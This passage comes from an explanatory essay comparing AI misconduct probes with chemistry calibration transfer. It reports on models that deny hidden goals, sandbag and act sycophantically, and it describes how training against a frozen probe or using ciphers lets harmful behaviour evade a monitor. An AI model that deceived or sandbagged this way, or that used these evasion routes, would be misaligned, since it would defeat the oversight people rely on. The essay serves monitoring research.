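- the margin and minimum recall, with the date on which the lab set them
- recall and false-positive rates with their confidence intervals, overall and for each category, including failed tests
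- the dates on which the monitor went into and out of service
- the name of the person who approved it, and the reasons for any exception.

In drug manufacturing, the site's quality unit has to approve even changes that the firm doesn't report to FDA. A lab could apply the same rule by having someone outside the team that built the monitor sign the record.

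## Where does the comparison with instruments break down?

The comparison breaks down most seriously for monitors of the model's own misconduct. A wheat sample contains the same amount of protein whichever spectrometer measures it, but two models can behave differently on the same prompt. A lab then needs new labels for each model, which removes most of the benefit of transfer. Training can also change a model in ways that defeat a particular probe, though refitting the probe has usually fixed the problem. A new model may also misbehave in ways the old data don't cover. Chemists have a similar problem with new ingredients, and their remedy works for monitors too, but only once somebody has found examples of the new misbehavior.

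### When the label describes the model's conduct

Duan's four monitors all detect properties of the prompt, so their labels stay correct through any update.

The comparison breaks down for lies, because the same statement can be a lie from one model and true from another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two versions gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one was lying. Nobody could tell the denials apart by reading them, but a probe on the activations separated them with an AUC of 0.995.

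The label can even change without an update to the model. One version of the model steered customers toward a fictional cloud provider when its instructions said they were on the enterprise tier, and behaved normally with free users. It told both groups that it had no such goal. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to a free user.

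Alpman and Altun's sycophancy experiment shows how much such differences matter. On prompts in which the user's opinion went against both models' own answers, two models made the same choice, to give in or not, 69.8% of the time. Much of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 59%. Two models would agree that often if each independently gave in on 71% of the prompts (0.71² + 0.29² = 0.59). Kappa is then (0.698 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.26, so the models achieved only about a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance.

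To find out how this affects a moved probe, Alpman and Altun tested each probe on the old model's activations with the old model's labels, then on the same activations with the new model's labels, and finally on the new model after moving it. Any loss in the second test comes from the labels alone, and any further loss in the third comes from moving the probe.

| Prompts | Type of probe | AUC, old model and old labels | AUC, old model and new labels | AUC, moved probe and new labels | Share of loss due to labels |
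|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts both models | Difference of means | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98% |
| User contradicts both models | Logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% |
| All 300 | Difference of means | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% |
| All 300 | Logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% |

In the top row, moving the probe barely reduced its performance. A better map would have helped little, because the probe would still predict what the old model does. For the difference-of-means probe, the difference between the two models' labels matters less in the full set, probably because that set includes prompts where the user already agrees with the model. Neither model has to change its answer to agree with the user on those prompts, so their labels match, and kappa rises to 0.53.

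The exact shares are uncertain because the prompts cover only 32 claims and the study compared four models. In the top row, the 95% interval for the loss from moving the probe runs from −0.045 to +0.043. Still, label disagreement accounts for at least a third of the loss in three of the four rows and nearly a third in the other, and correcting the activations cannot recover that part of the loss.

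Validation is also harder. A lab can compare the old and new monitors on the same harmful prompts only if each prompt has the same correct label for both models. If one model lies in reply to a prompt and the other doesn't, the lab has to measure each monitor's recall on a separate set of lies, which takes more examples.

The new labels are also less reliable than a combustion test for protein. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, then asked again under pressure and checked whether the two answers contradicted each other. Lie rates varied between models, such as 20% for Qwen3-235B and 42% for GPT-OSS-120B. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels, about a quarter changed. One reason is that a hint from the user can randomly change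 an uncertain answer in either direction, which looks like sycophancy half the time. Some of the disagreement between Alpman and Altun's models may be this kind of noise.

A lab can avoid part of the problem by training the probe on falsehoods that anyone can check from the transcript, such as an assistant misreporting the result of a search. Those labels hold for every model, so the lab can run the same transcripts through each new model and refit the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes this way on 163,016 transcripts, then tested them on the hidden-goal denials. The AUC was above 0.90 for five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the remaining one.

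The worst result, from a version that had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose, may be due to a faulty label. Hollinsworth and colleagues found signs that this version didn't always represent doing badly as its goal. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. A simpler method did about as well as the probes overall, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. It asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two possible replies.

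### Training against a monitor

Developers can train a model to lower a probe's score in the hope that its behaviour will improve, whereas nobody adjusts a spectrometer to make it report less protein. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this kind of training on Mistral 7B and on a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, both of which comply with many harmful requests. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote replies, a probe scored them for harmfulness, and a LoRA update trained the model to lower the scores. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's ordinary replies.

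With a frozen probe, training quickly produced activations that the probe classified as safe, but the replies stayed harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved in the same direction, until the harmful ones lay on the safe side of the probe's boundary. Newly trained probes could still separate the two, with an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral, the same as before the training, and 0.90 on Llama, up from 0.89.

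Lowering all the scores equally is an easy way for a model to evade the monitor, because it doesn't require the model to treat harmful requests any differently from harmless ones. In the earlier worked example, lowering every score by three standard deviations would cut recall at the old threshold from 75% to 1% without changing the AUC.

Refitting the probe after every round prevents this, because the boundary moves with the activations. Each refit used the same 1,500 labeled replies. The model's own replies became much less harmful, and the probe's weights turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. New probes fitted at the end had an AUC of 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama. In a similar experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, new probes reached 0.98, compared with 0.99 before. These tests used recorded replies that the trained models hadn't written, so they show that the models' activations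 still distinguish harmful or dishonest text when the models process it. They are weaker evidence that a probe would catch the models' own misconduct.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used the probe less directly and saw less evasion. Their model, Gemma-3-1B, wrote five replies to each toxic comment. They used a probe to pick the most and least toxic replies, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. They compared this with using ten probes and with using a text classifier instead of a probe. They also kept two probes that were not used in the training.

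| What picked the replies | Toxic replies afterwards | AUC of probes used in training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes probably stayed accurate because preference training uses only which reply was preferred, so it doesn't directly push the activations along the probes' weights. When Wehner and Fritz added the probe's score to the training objective as a penalty, the original probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty. A new probe reached 0.973. They think the scores had mostly fallen by similar amounts, which would be a milder version of the shift in the later study. They conclude that a lab that can retrain its probes has little need for an ensemble.

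The text classifier's row is the most surprising, because the probes lost the most accuracy there even though no probe was used in the training. If that result holds up, ordinary training for better behaviour can damage a monitor by accident. But it comes from one run of a very small model, and only 11% of the replies were still toxic, which left few positive examples for measuring the AUC.

Evasion may also depend on model size and detector quality. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* covers models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When the lie detector used in training caught at least 80% of deceptive replies, less deception went undetected in larger models than in smaller ones.

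The chemists' template therefore still mostly applies after a model is trained against probes. The lab has to refit any probe it trained against and keep at least one probe out of the training. Rescoring stored prompts should reveal the shift, because scores on harmless prompts fall too. But both studies used labels to refit their probes, so nobody has shown that realignment without labels works after this kind of training. Longer or stronger training might also hide a property more thoroughly than 50 rounds did.

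### Misconduct that the old data don't contain

The earlier two-channel calibration, protein = 8 + 15A₁ − 5A₂, also shows how a new ingredient can cause errors. If the ingredient contains no protein but raises the first reading by 0.1, the calibration overestimates protein by 1.5 points. A perfect transfer reproduces this error on the child instrument. Similarly, a perfectly transferred probe misses whatever the original probe missed.

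These blind spots can be large even when the model hasn't changed. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a general deception probe on Gemma 2 9B by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, then tested it on ten datasets. The AUC was 0.984 for a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie, 0.518 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and 0.374, worse than guessing, when the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned.

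Probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained the signal but the general probe didn't pick it up. Even if a lab moved the general probe to a new model without any loss, the probe would still fail to detect sandbagging.

New abilities can add further blind spots, because realignment fits a map that converts the new model's activations into close approximations of the old model's. Suppose some users write harmful requests in a cipher that only the new model can decode. In the old model, these requests produced much the same activations as meaningless text, which the old probe scored as harmless. If the lab fits the map on prompts that include such requests, the map will tend to convert their new activations into ones the probe scores as harmless, even if the new model clearly represents the requests as harmful.

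### Can a lab extend a monitor the way chemists extend a calibration?

When a new crop or ingredient appears, chemists analyse some samples of it, add them to the calibration set and refit. The same approach works for monitors once a lab has examples to add. When Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned language models to detect lies, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in the training. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples.

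On kinds of lies missing from the training set, the AUC was only 0.70 to 0.75, and combining more kinds in training didn't help. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging. The exception was a detector trained on false denials of one ability, which transferred to a model losing at chess on purpose. Hopkins and colleagues attribute that transfer to surface similarity.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results from adding data. Their probes kept improving on unfamiliar tests as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts. Each training set drew equally on the same 28 groups of data, so the result shows that more examples helped, but not how much new kinds of examples would add. Their labels were also much cleaner, with an estimated error rate of 0.74%.

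The chemists' routine is less useful for discovering new kinds of misconduct. New crops arrive every year in large amounts, and the combustion test still measures their protein correctly, but a new kind of misconduct may be rare, and a reviewer may not recognize it. For example, someone who reads a sandbagged answer sees a mistake but can't tell whether the model could have done better.

Chemistry has had failures of this kind too. In 2008, Chinese milk turned out to contain melamine, which suppliers had added to make watered-down milk pass protein tests. The standard reference methods calculate protein from nitrogen, and melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. More analyses of the same type would have given the same wrong result. Laboratories had to know to look for melamine and use a separate test for it.

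A lab can try to prepare for misconduct it hasn't seen. Chemists sometimes simulate an ingredient by adding its known spectrum to their old data. The nearest equivalent for a lab is to write training examples for the kinds of deception it can imagine. Natarajan and colleagues did something similar with pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truths. Using the best pair for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797. The higher figure is optimistic because they chose the best pairs by their test results. Even with the best pair, the AUC for sandbagging reached only 0.657.
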